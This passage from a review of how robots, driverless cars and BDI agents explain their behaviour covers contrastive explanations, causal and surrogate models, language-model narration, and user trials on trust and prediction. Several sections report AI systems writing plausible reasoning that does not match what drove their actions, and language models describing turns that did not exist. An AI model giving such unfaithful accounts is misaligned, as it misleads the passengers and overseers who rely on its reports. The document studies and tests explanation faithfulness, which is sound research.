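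To find this answer, a program needs only to search the tree and have a record of which conditions were true. Chakraborti and colleagues' program, by contrast, had to solve the planning problem again for each correction it tried.

### When the foil is different or unstated

The filter doesn't always shorten the answer. Suppose the person asks why the agent got its own card instead of going to the shop. The only goal above both actions is "get coffee", so the algorithm has to consider every goal above the card, and the answer includes all six factors. These include Ann's absence, which has nothing to do with the shop, and the preference between cards. The algorithm finds the right place in the tree, but at an ordinary "choose one" goal it reports on all the options, including ones the person didn't ask about.

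When the person names no foil, the algorithm produces an answer for each valid foil and combines the answers. A foil F is valid if the agent did not do F but could have done it in place of X. Checking this properly would mean exploring everything the agent might have done, so Winikoff uses a simpler test. X and F must be on different branches of a "choose one" goal, and each must be a possible first action on its branch.

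For the agent's own card, the valid foils are a colleague's card, going to Ann's office and going to the shop. The answer for the shop alone includes all six factors, so the combined answer is no shorter than the full one. Under the same test, there is no valid foil for going to the kitchen, which is never the first action on its branch. With no answers to combine, the explanation would be empty, so a program would need to use the full one instead.

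Guessing a single foil is risky too. In another of Winikoff's examples, a rescue drone with a low battery moves towards a charging station. With charging as the foil, the contrastive answer is only that the drone was not at the station yet. Someone who expected the drone to continue its mission would want to hear about the low battery, which this answer leaves out.

Winikoff suggests having users state the foil. *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue* (Dennis and Oren, 2021) describes an alternative, a conversation in which the person and the agent gradually reveal their own versions of events until they find where these differ. This takes more effort from the person, but the agent doesn't have to guess what they expected.

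### How much shorter contrastive answers are

Winikoff used 1,000 randomly generated trees to measure how many fewer factors contrastive explanations contain than full ones. Each tree had at least 20 nodes and no more than five levels, and each goal had between two and five children. These settings roughly match a 22-node tree that other researchers had written for a robot making pancakes. For every action with a valid foil, the program generated the full explanation and one contrastive explanation per foil, then counted the factors in each.

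Once the full explanation had more than about ten factors, the median contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same size even as the full one grew. This makes sense because the full explanation collects factors all the way up the tree and from earlier actions, while the contrastive one usually needs only the part of the tree near the choice. A robot with many more plans might therefore still be able to give a short answer.

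The result is less certain for real robots, since nobody designed the random trees to do anything, and the program set many of the conditions to true or false by chance. Winikoff also tried two trees from a programming competition, one for controlling an elevator and one for logistics. Contrastive explanations were shorter for both, but the plotted results suggest that they usually kept more than half of the factors, compared with a third in the coffee answer. The test also used only stated foils, so it doesn't show how much shorter explanations would be for the many why-questions that leave the foil out.

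A short explanation is not always a good one. Winikoff and Sidorenko found evidence in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* that explanations with a single factor are too short. Participants in a trial of the 2026 algorithm did not consistently prefer the contrastive explanations.

### What the designer has to supply

The algorithm can only report reasons that a designer has put in the tree. Adding them takes little extra work for the beer robot, because its plans already contain the goals and conditions. For the hallway robot, someone would first have to replace the weighted sum with a choice between named options, and the robot might move less smoothly as a result.

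The names in the tree also need care, because people rely on them to understand the explanation. The coffee agent would behave the same way if its designer had called the first option "goal 17", but "I wanted goal 17" would explain nothing. A misleading name is worse, because it can make the explanation false. If a BDI version of the hallway robot had a goal called "keep clear of people" whose only condition was that something is in the way, the robot would give that goal as its reason even for avoiding a cardboard box. BDI agents are therefore easier to explain faithfully only if the names match what the program checks.

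Preferences raise a similar problem. The 2026 algorithm infers that an agent preferred its choice if another option was available and the agent did not take it. If the program chose at random, the explanation "I preferred my own card" would be false, though it would sound like a reason. Even when the preference is real, stating it doesn't explain why the agent has it.

An earlier version of the algorithm, in *Why Bad Coffee?* by Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, also labels each way of getting coffee with its quality, cost and distance, and records which of these matters most. The agent can then say that it went to the shop because the coffee there is the best and quality is its most important consideration. It can also mention failed attempts, such as going to Ann's office and finding that she had left for a meeting. Someone still has to decide that quality matters more than cost, but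 a listener can see why the agent preferred the shop.

The wording of explanations is also a problem. The earlier program could write its own English, but it produced sentences such as "I needed to pay shop in order to getCoffee shop". For the 2026 trial, software found the factors and a person wrote the sentences. In two of the six published examples, a drone that has agreed to deliver supplies explains that it has "a task to guide the first responder". The algorithm could not have caught this mistake, whether it came from the tree or from the person writing the English. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) reports that other researchers have given a BDI agent's "mind state" to a language model and let it write the answer. This should read better, but it adds another step that could introduce errors.

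A tree also doesn't record when things happened. If the agent gets coffee at nine, when Ann is out, and again at eleven, when Ann is in, the same branch needs two different explanations. In *AgentSpeaX*, Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues therefore use a time-stamped record of the plans the agent carried out and what it believed at each moment. Their program ignores built-in actions whose effects nobody has described, so its explanations can still have gaps.

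### Where the agent's beliefs come from

When the coffee agent says that Ann was not in her office, the listener may well ask how it knew. People who wrote questions for household robots rated this kind of question among the most important. The agent can't answer it from the tree, because the tree represents the belief only as true or false.

Davies and Esfandiari can take the explanation one step further back. Someone asks why the beer robot ordered beer instead of getting one from the fridge. Their program finds the plan the robot used, πᴿ, and then a plan containing the foil, πᶠ. If several plans contain it, the program picks the one whose preconditions are most similar to those of πᴿ. It then lists the preconditions that only the foil's plan has,

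Δ = Pre(πᶠ) \ Pre(πᴿ),

and searches the log for the last event that made each of them false. In this case, the robot had believed there was beer in the fridge until it got there and removed that belief. The user learns when the robot changed its mind as well as what it believed.

This method identifies what made the foil impossible, so it gives no explanation when the foil was possible but less attractive. For instance, the agent could have borrowed a colleague's card, since no event in the log had ruled that out. In that case, Winikoff's algorithm cites the preference.

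*Behaviour Explanation via Causal Analysis of Mental States* (Khan, 2022) provides a logic for tracing the causes of an agent's beliefs and goals. In the main example, a rescue drone will not fly to a place where it knows there is a thunderstorm, and a controller can warn it about one. One could therefore explain a detour by the drone's knowledge of the storm, and that knowledge by the controller's warning. But the logic assumes that whatever an agent knows is true, so it does not cover a drone that has misread its sensors.

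Such mistakes are often what people most need explained. Suppose the coffee agent checks Ann's office with a camera and misses her because she is sitting behind a large monitor. "I believed Ann was not in her office" is a faithful explanation of why it went to the kitchen, but it doesn't explain the mistake. To explain the mistake, someone has to examine the image and the program that classified it, which again means dealing with pixels and probabilities. A person who made the same mistake could explain it by saying, "I looked in and didn't see her."

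### Ascribing beliefs and intentions from the outside

Most robots are not BDI agents. Winikoff suggests that the contrastive method might still apply to them if someone first used their observed behaviour to ascribe beliefs and intentions to them. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) do something similar for ordinary why-questions in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, with a method that needs only a record of the machine's actions and the situations in which it took them.

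A person first chooses terms for describing situations, such as "pedestrian nearby", and lists desires the machine might have. The program then estimates from the record how likely the machine is to take each action in each situation, and what situation will follow. The strength of the machine's intention to fulfil desire d in situation s, written I_d(s), is the total probability of all paths from s that end with d being fulfilled. If this is above a chosen threshold, the program ascribes the intention. A higher threshold makes the ascriptions more reliable but leaves more of the behaviour unexplained.

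Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, applied this to 830 recordings of city driving, each about 20 seconds long. With a threshold of 0.5, they could ascribe at least one intention 75.7% of the time, and they put the chance that the car would fulfil it at 92%. The most common intention by far was to stay in lane, which makes these figures less impressive. They also show only that the ascriptions predict the car's behaviour, not that anything in its software corresponds to them.

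One recording shows how such an explanation can fail. The car under study braked when another car cut in without signalling. When Montese and colleagues queried the program about the braking, its explanation was that braking would further a lane change to the left, though with an expected gain in intention of only 0.008. The car had almost certainly braked to avoid a collision, but the program's list of desires did not include avoiding collisions. In the same recording, the program was late to detect the car's intention to change lanes because its map was missing part of a lane divider.

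*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that many different beliefs may predict the same behaviour in the situations of interest, and that there may be no fact about which of them a system has. Montese and colleagues' list of desires includes ignoring stop signs, and their program ascribed this intention to the car 3.2% of the time. But the program took the position of the signs from a map, not from the car's perception, so it would ascribe the same intention to a car that had never detected the sign as to one that had detected it and driven on. If the car were a BDI agent, an engineer could look up whether it believed there was a stop sign ahead.

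## Learned controllers and explanations written by language models

Unlike a BDI agent, a neural network that drives a car from camera images has no stored beliefs for an engineer to look up. It takes in the brightness of every pixel, multiplies and adds these values through many layers, and outputs a steering angle or a path. Training adjusts the multipliers until the results resemble good driving, but it doesn't require any of the numbers computed along the way to mean "pedestrian" or "wait".

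A driverless car with a learned controller might slow down at a crossing where someone is waiting. Its network may contain values, perhaps spread over thousands of units, that differ reliably between scenes with and without pedestrians. But the controller may instead have learned to slow down for the painted stripes, because the drivers it imitates usually slow down there. In that case, the explanation "I slowed down for the pedestrian" would not correspond to anything in the network.

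Researchers have therefore looked for explanations elsewhere, including in the controller's behaviour, in the machine's logs and in text that the controller itself produces.

### Imitating the controller with a simpler model

A surrogate model is a simple, readable program that imitates a complicated one. One kind, the linear model tree, sorts situations by yes-or-no questions and then applies a short formula to each group. Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026) report in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* that Gjærum and colleagues used such trees to give real-time counterfactual explanations of black-box models, whose calculations people cannot follow.

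To build one for the car at the crossing, an engineer would record thousands of moments from its drives and describe each in ordinary terms, such as the distance to the nearest pedestrian. Software would then look for the questions and formulas that best reproduce the speeds the network chose. With invented figures, the result might be:

- If a pedestrian is within 30 metres, the speed in km/h is 10 + d, where d is the distance in metres.
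- Otherwise, the speed is 40 km/h.

For a pedestrian 20 metres away, this surrogate predicts 30 km/h. It also implies that the car would have stayed at 40 km/h if the pedestrian had been more than 30 metres away, which is the information needed to answer a contrastive question.

The engineer can check the imitation on moments that the software did not use to build it. Let f(oᵢ) be the speed the network chooses for image oᵢ, g(xᵢ) the speed the surrogate gives for the description xᵢ, and ε the largest acceptable error. The surrogate's fidelity is the share of test moments for which

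|f(oᵢ) − g(xᵢ)| ≤ ε.

When fidelity is 95%, the remaining 5% may include the odd behaviour that people ask about. The surrogate can also match the network for the wrong reason, because xᵢ contains only what the engineer thought to include. If xᵢ leaves out the painted stripes, and pedestrians mostly stand near stripes, the surrogate will attribute the stripes' effect to the pedestrians. A missing term caused a similar error in Montese and colleagues' program, which explained a car's sudden braking as part of a lane change.

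### Separating causes from coincidences

A causal model is designed to avoid this mistake. It records which things affect which others, often as a diagram with arrows, and can distinguish between seeing something and bringing it about. Marfil and colleagues organise their review around three levels of causal knowledge described by Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie:

- Association, P(y | x), is how likely y is when one observes x.
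- Intervention, P(y | do(x)), is how likely y is when one makes x happen.
- A counterfactual concerns a case that has already occurred, and what would have happened in it if x had been different.

Suppose half the stretches of road on the car's route have a crossing. Pedestrians are present at 80% of the crossings and 10% of the other stretches. The car slows down at 90% of the crossings and 10% of the other stretches, whether or not anyone is there. Among the stretches with a pedestrian, the share where it slows down is

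P(slow | pedestrian) = (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.81.

The same calculation for stretches without a pedestrian gives about 0.25. Anyone who had only the logs would conclude that the car slows down for people. But if experimenters placed a pedestrian on every stretch, the result would be

P(slow | do(pedestrian)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5,

and it would still be 0.5 if they kept everyone away. The pedestrians have no effect on this car.

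Robots can use such models to explain their failures. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro did this with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of connected variables with probabilities attached. Marfil and colleagues place their method at the level of intervention. Most of the other methods in the review's comparison explain planned tasks, and only the linear model trees explain black-box models.

A causal model may explain a network's behaviour well enough without showing what happens inside the network. Someone who asks why the car slowed down can learn a good deal from a model that correctly predicts which changes to the scene would have kept it from slowing down. Getting the model's arrows right is difficult, though. An engineer who left out the stripes would be no better off than before, and testing each arrow means changing one thing at a time and running the car again.

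### Having a language model narrate the record

Language models seem to offer a quicker way to write explanations, since they can turn almost any record into readable sentences without the templates that the CoBots needed. The main risk is that they also write readable sentences about things that did not happen. In *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) tried to limit this risk by giving the language model a finished explanation to reword. The explanation came from an ontology, a formal vocabulary of things and relations from which a program can draw logical conclusions.

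In a laboratory, a robot arm and a person inspected trays of 12 computer drive cases, and the robot left any case it was unsure about to the person. For each of 18 runs, the researchers recorded how long it took, how many inspections it needed and how often the robot was unsure. Their program classed a value as typical if it fell within the narrowest range that covered at least 68% of the runs, and a run as typical if all three of its values were. It then compared all 153 pairs of runs at three levels of detail.

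The program's English was accurate but very hard to read. One comparison begins, "'Plan X' is cheaper plan than and is shorter plan than". Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues instructed a small open-weight model, gpt-oss:20b, to shorten and simplify each text without changing its meaning.

| Level of detail | Average words before | Average words after | Reduction | Similarity to the original (0 to 1) |
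|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 19 | 33% | 0.71 |
| 2 | 742 | 105 | 86% | 0.87 |
| 3 | 1,789 | 132 | 93% | 0.79 |

The reworded texts also scored much better on a standard readability formula at the two higher levels. The similarity scores are weaker evidence that the rewording kept the meaning, because they compare how often each word occurs in the two texts and ignore word order. "The first plan is shorter than the second" would count as a perfect match for "the second plan is shorter than the first".

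A user could also ask for a shorter version, which cut the longer texts to a little over 60 words. In the published example, the first rewording calls one plan typical and the other atypical. The shorter version still calls the first plan typical but omits that the second is atypical, which may be what a supervisor most needs to know.

In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, Young, Lian and colleagues (2026) had a language model speak while a robot guide dog was moving. The robot, a four-legged machine with a rigid handle, led people along a hallway with chairs and pedestrians. The language model received a list of detected obstacles and, in two of the three versions, the robot's planned route. It turned these into comments of up to eight words, such as "Chair on left, moving right".

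| What the language model received | Time between comments | Average satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles in the latest camera frame | 3 seconds | 3.30 |
| The same, plus the route | 3 seconds | 3.74 |
| Obstacles in the last four frames, plus the route | 2 seconds | 3.26 |

Twelve people walked two routes with each version. Two were blind or visually impaired, and the other ten were sighted and wore eye masks. They liked the middle version best, but after correction for multiple comparisons, only its advantage in satisfaction over the third version was statistically significant. The third version gave the language model more information and also made the robot speak more often, so it's unclear whether people disliked the added information or the more frequent speech. Sighted participants found the frequent comments excessive, while the two visually impaired participants did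 not report being overloaded.

A comment like "Chair on left, moving right" implies that the robot is moving right because of the chair. The language model had information about the chair and the route but not about the calculation that connected them. The same comment would fit if the hallway bent to the right at that point and the robot would have turned without the chair. Some comments described turns that did not exist. One visually impaired participant trusted the robot because "it wasn't guessing", but a language model can sound just as certain when it describes a turn incorrectly.

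### Controllers that produce words as well as movements

Narration is added to a controller that works without it, but other developers train a single system to produce both words and movements. *Wayve unveils AI model Lingo-1 that explains its decision making* (Smyth, 2023) describes an early version from the driverless car company Wayve. According to Freethink's *Self-driving cars can now tell passengers what they’re thinking*, Wayve had drivers comment aloud on what they were doing, following a fixed protocol, and combined its driving software with a language model to produce similar commentary.

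Such training teaches a system what a human driver would say in a given scene. A driver who slows down at a crossing says that someone is waiting there, so the system learns to say this too, even if its own controller slowed down in response to the painted stripes. Human commentary makes the explanations sound natural, but it does not by itself make them faithful to what caused the controller's action.

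More recent systems are often vision-language-action models, which take in images and instructions and output movements for a car or a robot arm. Developers start with a model that has learned from text and pictures on the internet, then train it on recorded demonstrations. Many also train it to write out its reasoning before it acts. The driverless car company Motional (2026) has released nuReasoning, a dataset for training driving systems to reason about unusual situations.

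*NaviDriveVLM* (2026) observes that in most earlier driving models, reasoning served mainly as an extra explanation rather than as a separate step that controlled the car. It makes reasoning a separate stage that feeds the motion planner. *GridDriver* (2026) describes a model that works from a bird's-eye view of the surroundings and produces a path and an explanation together. Altering the language affected the planned path, but the paper also reports problems with the reasoning's consistency and how well it matched the scene.

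Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which only has to improve the driving. Let o be the images, z the written reasoning and a the path. The model first generates the text and then the path:

π(a, z | o) = π(z | o) π(a | z, o).

The last term contains o as well as z, so the model can compute its path directly from the images without using the text it has just written. For the reasoning to be faithful in the strictest sense, the path would have to depend on the text alone. If someone changed "keep lane" to "turn right", the car would have to turn right, whatever the images showed. A model that drives well probably could not meet this condition, because the words "turn right" don't specify how sharply the road bends.

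Foutter and colleagues first used 200 scenes to compare versions of Alpamayo, a family of driving models, from before and after a training stage that rewards better driving. The later version often predicted a more accurate path even when its reasoning was unchanged or worse. This suggests that better driving does not guarantee better explanations.

They then trained a second model, Pinocchio, to check whether the description matches the scene, the justification matches the description, the chosen manoeuvre matches the justification, and the path matches both the manoeuvre and the justification. They used the results of these checks as a reward to train a driving model to produce more consistent reasoning. On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, 61.4% of this model's outputs were consistent, compared with 43.4% for a model rewarded only for accurate paths. Its average path error was about 4%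 larger than the other model's.

Pinocchio learned from the judgements of another model, Gemini, which also scored the final test, so part of the gain may come from learning what Gemini scores highly. Gemini did agree with most human judges on 87% to 95% of a sample, depending on the step. A more basic problem, which Foutter and colleagues acknowledge, is that a model can write a perfectly consistent account that doesn't describe how it chose its path.

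### Removing the cited reason

An engineer can test a learned controller's explanation the same way as the hallway robot's, by removing the cited reason from the scene and running the controller again. Foutter and colleagues give the example of a car that is said to change lanes because a fallen tree blocks its way. If that is the true reason, the car should continue straight once the tree is gone.

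The car at the crossing approaches at 40 km/h, plans to slow to 12 km/h, and generates the explanation "I am slowing down for the pedestrian." To test this explanation, an engineer edits the camera images and records the lowest speed the controller now plans. These speeds are also invented.

| Scene | Lowest planned speed |
|---|---|
| Original | 12 km/h |
| Pedestrian removed | 13 km/h |
| Stripes removed | 37 km/h |
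| Pedestrian and stripes removed | 40 km/h |
| Litter bin removed | 12 km/h |

Removing the pedestrian changes the speed by 1 km/h, while removing the stripes changes it by 25 km/h. The explanation is plausible but not faithful, and a passenger who believed it would wrongly expect the car to slow down for someone crossing between junctions. Removing the litter bin serves as a check, because if that had also changed the speed, the controller might have been reacting to traces of the editing.

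The engineer needs the fourth row because a car can have two sufficient reasons for slowing down. If either the pedestrian or the stripes alone would bring it down to 12 km/h, removing just one changes nothing, and both would wrongly appear irrelevant. Many language-based controllers also involve some randomness, so the engineer should run each scene several times and compare averages. The engineer should also read the new explanations. If the car still mentions a pedestrian after the engineer has removed the only one, its explanations do not depend on the scene in the way they should.

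This test edits the scene to see whether the thing cited in the explanation affects the car's path. Changing "keep lane" to "turn right" in the model's written reasoning tests instead whether the words affect the path. An explanation can pass the first test and fail the second. If the car slows down because of the pedestrian and the model separately writes a sentence about the pedestrian, the sentence correctly explains the car's behaviour even though it didn't influence it. That is probably enough for a passenger.

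In a related test, Foutter and colleagues added hazards instead of removing them. They used Gemini to edit fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists into 66 driving scenes, and then to judge whether each model's reasoning and path were suitable responses to the hazards.

| Model | Reasoning responded | Path responded | Both, with the hazard as the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with Pinocchio | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
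| Trained only for accurate paths | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

The best model's path responded to the hazard in about 21 scenes, but its reasoning also gave the hazard as the cause in only five. So when the car did the right thing, the model's reasoning usually did not correctly explain why. The reverse also happened when a cyclist was painted into a scene: the model trained only for accurate paths wrote that it should slow down, then planned to speed up.

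Foutter and colleagues describe their model as 1.6 times as responsive as Alpamayo, but that ratio comes from five scenes against three. None of the models had seen AI-generated images in training, which may have lowered all the scores. Adding a hazard also mixes up bad driving with unfaithful explanation. A model that never notices the cyclist drives badly, but its explanation may still be faithful to what it did notice. Removing the cited reason avoids this problem because the test starts from an explanation the model has given.

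### Building named concepts into the planner

Developers can restrict the planner to make it use the concepts it reports, instead of checking its explanations afterwards. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, contrasts this with natural-language explanations, which people can understand but which may be inaccurate. CW-Net, which restricts the planner in this way, comes from MIT and Motional and appeared in *Nature* in September 2026, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. The following figures come from an earlier preprint that gives the details, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024).

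The original planner receives a list of detected objects, not raw images, but its choice is still opaque. Like the hallway robot, it compares candidate trajectories, in this case 146 of them. A neural network trained on 80 hours of human driving scores each one. An encoder E combines trajectory τᵢ with a summary h of the scene, and a final layer R turns the result into a reward:

rᵢ = R(E(h, τᵢ)).

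The car follows the trajectory with the highest reward. Kenny and colleagues replaced R with a concept classifier C and a new final layer R′:

rᵢ′ = R′(C(E(h, τᵢ))).

The classifier produces a value for each of eight or ten concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The researchers trained it on labelled scenes and trained R′ to choose the same trajectories as the original planner, without changing the rest of the network. In simulation, the new planner's driving performance differed from the original's by less than 1%. Since R′ receives only the concept values, these values must determine the planner's choice.

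The values may not match their labels. The classifier's average precision was 23%, so about three in four of the concepts it reported were wrong. Ranking 146 trajectories by eight or ten yes-or-no answers would also produce many ties, so R′ presumably relies on small differences between the values, which the label "approaching stopped vehicle" doesn't explain. A BDI agent whose goal has a misleading name poses a similar problem.

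The system was still useful on the road. During tests on a closed course, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the cause. But the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before each stop, although no vehicle was there. When the researchers removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place.

This intervention tested the driver's explanation, and the explanation failed. CW-Net's own explanation is harder to test this way because the stopped vehicle it cites doesn't exist and so can't be removed. An engineer could instead set the value of the stopped-vehicle concept to zero inside the network and see which trajectory is chosen. This would show whether the concept made the car stop, but not why the classifier detected a stopped vehicle, which Kenny and colleagues say CW-Net cannot explain.

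In another test, the car reliably stopped for a cyclist while the value for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed this and began to engage the self-driving mode at lower speeds. The caution was justified, because the planner had no suitable input for cyclists and had chosen trajectories that would have hit the cyclist. Each time, a separate rule-based safety system had overruled the planner and stopped the car. CW-Net's explanation was faithful to the planner, but explaining why the car stopped would have required information from the safety system.

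In a third case, the car stopped near parked vehicles and the driver blamed a passenger pick-up zone. The classifier's value for "close to another vehicle" was high. It fell when the driver moved the car away, and the car then drove on. In this test the classifier ran alongside the original planner without influencing it, so the design did not guarantee that the explanation was right, though it may well have been.

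Kenny and colleagues also showed videos of the three events to 120 people online. One group read CW-Net's explanations, and the other read only that the car had learned from human drivers. On a seven-point scale, the group that read the explanations agreed much less with the safety driver's mistaken ideas (3.37 against 5.46). This shows that people accepted the explanations, but they might have accepted false ones just as readily, since any other cause would have cast doubt on the driver's. MIT News reports that people in larger online studies also became better at predicting what the car would do.

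### Whether self-explanations help people predict behaviour

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, directly tested whether a language model's explanations of its own answers help people predict its other answers. Their 28 participants read a yes-or-no question and the answer from GPT-4, a language model from 2023. They then predicted GPT-4's answer to a related question, such as one with "some" in place of "all", first without its explanation and then with it.

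The explanations raised the accuracy of people's predictions only slightly, from 61.4% to 63.4%, where guessing would give about 50%. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, though some of this increase may have come from seeing the questions a second time.

Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also determined the answer to the second question. One participant read that certain American programmes provide free or cheap school lunches to eligible pupils, and used this to predict the answer to a question about how many pupils are guaranteed lunch. In other cases, a convincing detail led people to abandon a correct prediction. For example, one participant drew on GPT-4's comparison of mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and wrongly predicted its answer about police officers.

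Hong and Roth also had language models make the predictions. On average, explanations improved a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15. On questions that people also answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. Researchers who use language models in place of human participants may therefore greatly overestimate how much an explanation helps people.

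The instructions called GPT-4 a "robot", but it had no body or sensors and only answered general-knowledge questions. We can therefore learn little about robots from the size of the effect. Explanations might help more with a robot, because people often don't know at first what it can detect, as Thellman and Ziemke found with the curtain. But they might also help less, because a robot's behaviour depends on details of the scene that a short explanation leaves out.

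The gap between confidence and accuracy is more likely to carry over to robots, since a fluent explanation can be persuasive on any subject. It could also do more harm there. Someone who wrongly predicts GPT-4's view of police officers loses nothing, but someone who has heard the car's explanation that it slows down for pedestrians might step into the road where there is no marked crossing.

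## What explanations do to users in controlled trials

GPT-4's explanations made Hong and Roth's participants much more confident but barely more accurate. If the researchers had measured only confidence, the explanations would have looked very useful. Trials with robots and driverless cars face the same problem, because an explanation can affect people in several ways that need not go together. Someone who hears why a car braked may:

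- like the explanation;
- trust the car more, or less;
- feel that they understand the car;
- become better at predicting what the car will do next.

Researchers usually measure the first three by asking people for ratings, and only the fourth requires a test that people can fail. In *People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior*, the raters who favoured explanations about a car's goals were mostly reporting what they liked, as were the people who walked with the robot guide dog.

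### A pancake robot and a rescue drone

Winikoff tested the 2026 algorithm, which shortens a BDI agent's explanation to fit a foil, on adults recruited online. Of the 161 respondents, 30 failed at least one of two attention checks and another 27 gave inconsistent answers to two measures of trust. Excluding them left 104 people, or about 35 in each of three groups.

All participants read three short scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a drone helping a search-and-rescue team. One group read a full explanation of each action, one read a contrastive explanation, and one read none. In one scenario, the robot has no mixer and mixes the ingredients by hand. The full explanation was that the robot wanted to make pancake mix, wanted to make pancakes and did not have a mixer. The contrastive explanation was only that it did not have a mixer.

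After each set of scenarios, participants answered several questions about their trust in the machine. The table shows the median scores on a five-point scale.

| Explanation | Pancake robot | Rescue drone |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 3.5 | 3.67 |
| None | 3.33 | 3.5 |
| Full | 3.0 | 3.17 |

People trusted both machines more with contrastive explanations than with full ones (p = .009 for the robot and .042 for the drone), but neither kind produced reliably more trust than no explanation. The paper gives the figures in the bottom row when it compares full explanations with contrastive ones, but swaps them when it compares full explanations with none. The order of the three groups is the same either way.

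Winikoff also asked participants whether the machine had done what it should. In two of the six scenarios, people who read full explanations were less confident of this than people who read no explanation. In one, a robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and in the other, a drone that had agreed to guide a rescuer headed for a charging station because its battery was low. The paper's discussion describes full explanations as reducing trust, but the trust scores do not establish this.

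Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or too complex. The drone's explanation may also have raised a doubt, because it mentioned that the drone had received no new requests but left out the rescuer who was waiting for it.

At the end, all participants compared the full and contrastive explanations side by side. They preferred the full explanation in the spatula and charging scenarios, the same two where reading it had lowered people's confidence. They preferred the contrastive one in two other scenarios and had no clear preference in the rest. The contrastive explanation for the spatula was just "I did this because I have a spatula", which makes sense only to someone who expected the robot to toss the pancake.

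Contrastive explanations did not get higher quality ratings. They made people feel they understood the machine better in only one of six scenarios (p = .041), and with that many comparisons, one such result could easily be due to chance.

The scenarios in this trial had already given everyone the main facts, so people who had just read that there was no mixer learned nothing from the robot's explanation. Someone who walks into a kitchen and finds a robot stirring batter by hand may not know there is no mixer, so the trial doesn't show that robots needn't explain themselves.

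The trial also does not establish why contrastive explanations did better than full ones. They were shorter, and the trial included no equally short explanations chosen without a foil. Only the full explanations misstated the drone's task, so some people may have trusted the drone less because its explanation was wrong rather than long.

### Testing what people have learned

Two earlier trials tested people's knowledge as well as their opinions. In one, reported in *Towards Accountability* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021), 101 people looked at sequences of pictures showing a driverless car in traffic. Each of four groups read a different type of caption, which explained why the car acted as it did, why it did not do something else, what would happen if it did something else, or only what it was doing. Everyone then took a 30-question quiz without captions, in which they had to identify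 who had broken a traffic rule, predict the car's next action and choose the best description of a scene.

| Captions | Average quiz score (out of 30) | Average rating of the explanations (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Why not | 20.2 | 3.34 |
| Why | 17.8 | 3.83 |
| What | 16.1 | 2.83 |
| What if | 15.5 | 3.25 |

People who read the contrastive "why not" captions were better than every other group at working out who was at fault, and somewhat better at predicting the car's next action. Their overall understanding, measured by the whole quiz, was better than that of two of the other groups but not reliably better than that of the "why" group. The "why" group nevertheless liked its explanations most.

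The "why not" captions may have been better for assigning fault because of how they ended, rather than because they drew a contrast. After a near miss or a collision, they ended with an emphatic statement of the traffic rule, while the "why" captions only mentioned the offence. A "why" caption with the same ending might have worked as well.

People's quiz scores had almost no relation to changes in their trust (ρ = .04). Trust mostly fell during the study, understandably, since some of the pictures showed the car in a collision. Omeiza and Kunze report in *Explainability* that only the "why not" group made more positive comments about trust afterwards than before.

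At the University of California, Los Angeles, Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *A tale of two explanations*, studied a robot that had learned to open medicine bottles from human demonstrations. Some of the bottles had safety caps that the robot had to push or pinch while twisting. The researchers showed 150 people a video of the robot opening a bottle and another of it failing to open the same one. Five groups of 30 saw:

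- the videos alone;
- a live display of the steps the robot was planning;
- a live display of the forces on its gripper;
- both displays;
- a written summary after each video, which listed key actions such as pushing and twisting the cap three times.

Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the robot's ability to open a bottle. They then watched a new attempt without any explanation and repeatedly predicted the robot's next action from eight possibilities.

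Seeing the planned steps, with or without the forces, made people trust the robot more and predict its actions better than seeing the videos alone did. The forces alone made no reliable difference to either. The written summary improved predictions (p = .036) but did not increase trust.

Edmonds and colleagues treated accurate prediction as a second measure of trust, reasoning that people trust a machine more when they can predict it. The result for the written summary is a reason to treat prediction and trust separately. Someone who can predict that the robot will fail to open a bottle, because it will twist the cap without pushing it, has a good reason not to trust it with that bottle.

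### Trust in ratings and in behaviour

People's ratings may also be a poor guide to how they treat a machine. Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, measured how much people trusted a robot they were supervising, using surveys and an experiment that gave them two tasks at once. Explanations affected trust at first, but after several trials people trusted the robot equally whether or not they had received one. Participants' survey answers did not reflect the changes in their trust.

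*Evaluating Cognitive and Affective Intelligent Agent Explanations in a Long-Term Health-Support Application* (Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues, 2019) studied software that supports children with type 1 diabetes. According to Winikoff, participants who received explanations were less likely to follow the software's recommendations. Kaptein and colleagues speculated that the explanations may have contained things people already knew.

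Whether users follow a recommendation is a fifth outcome, and it is hard to interpret without the others. A child might ignore advice because the explanation was tedious, which would be a failure of the explanation, or because the explanation showed that the advice did not suit the situation, which might be a success.

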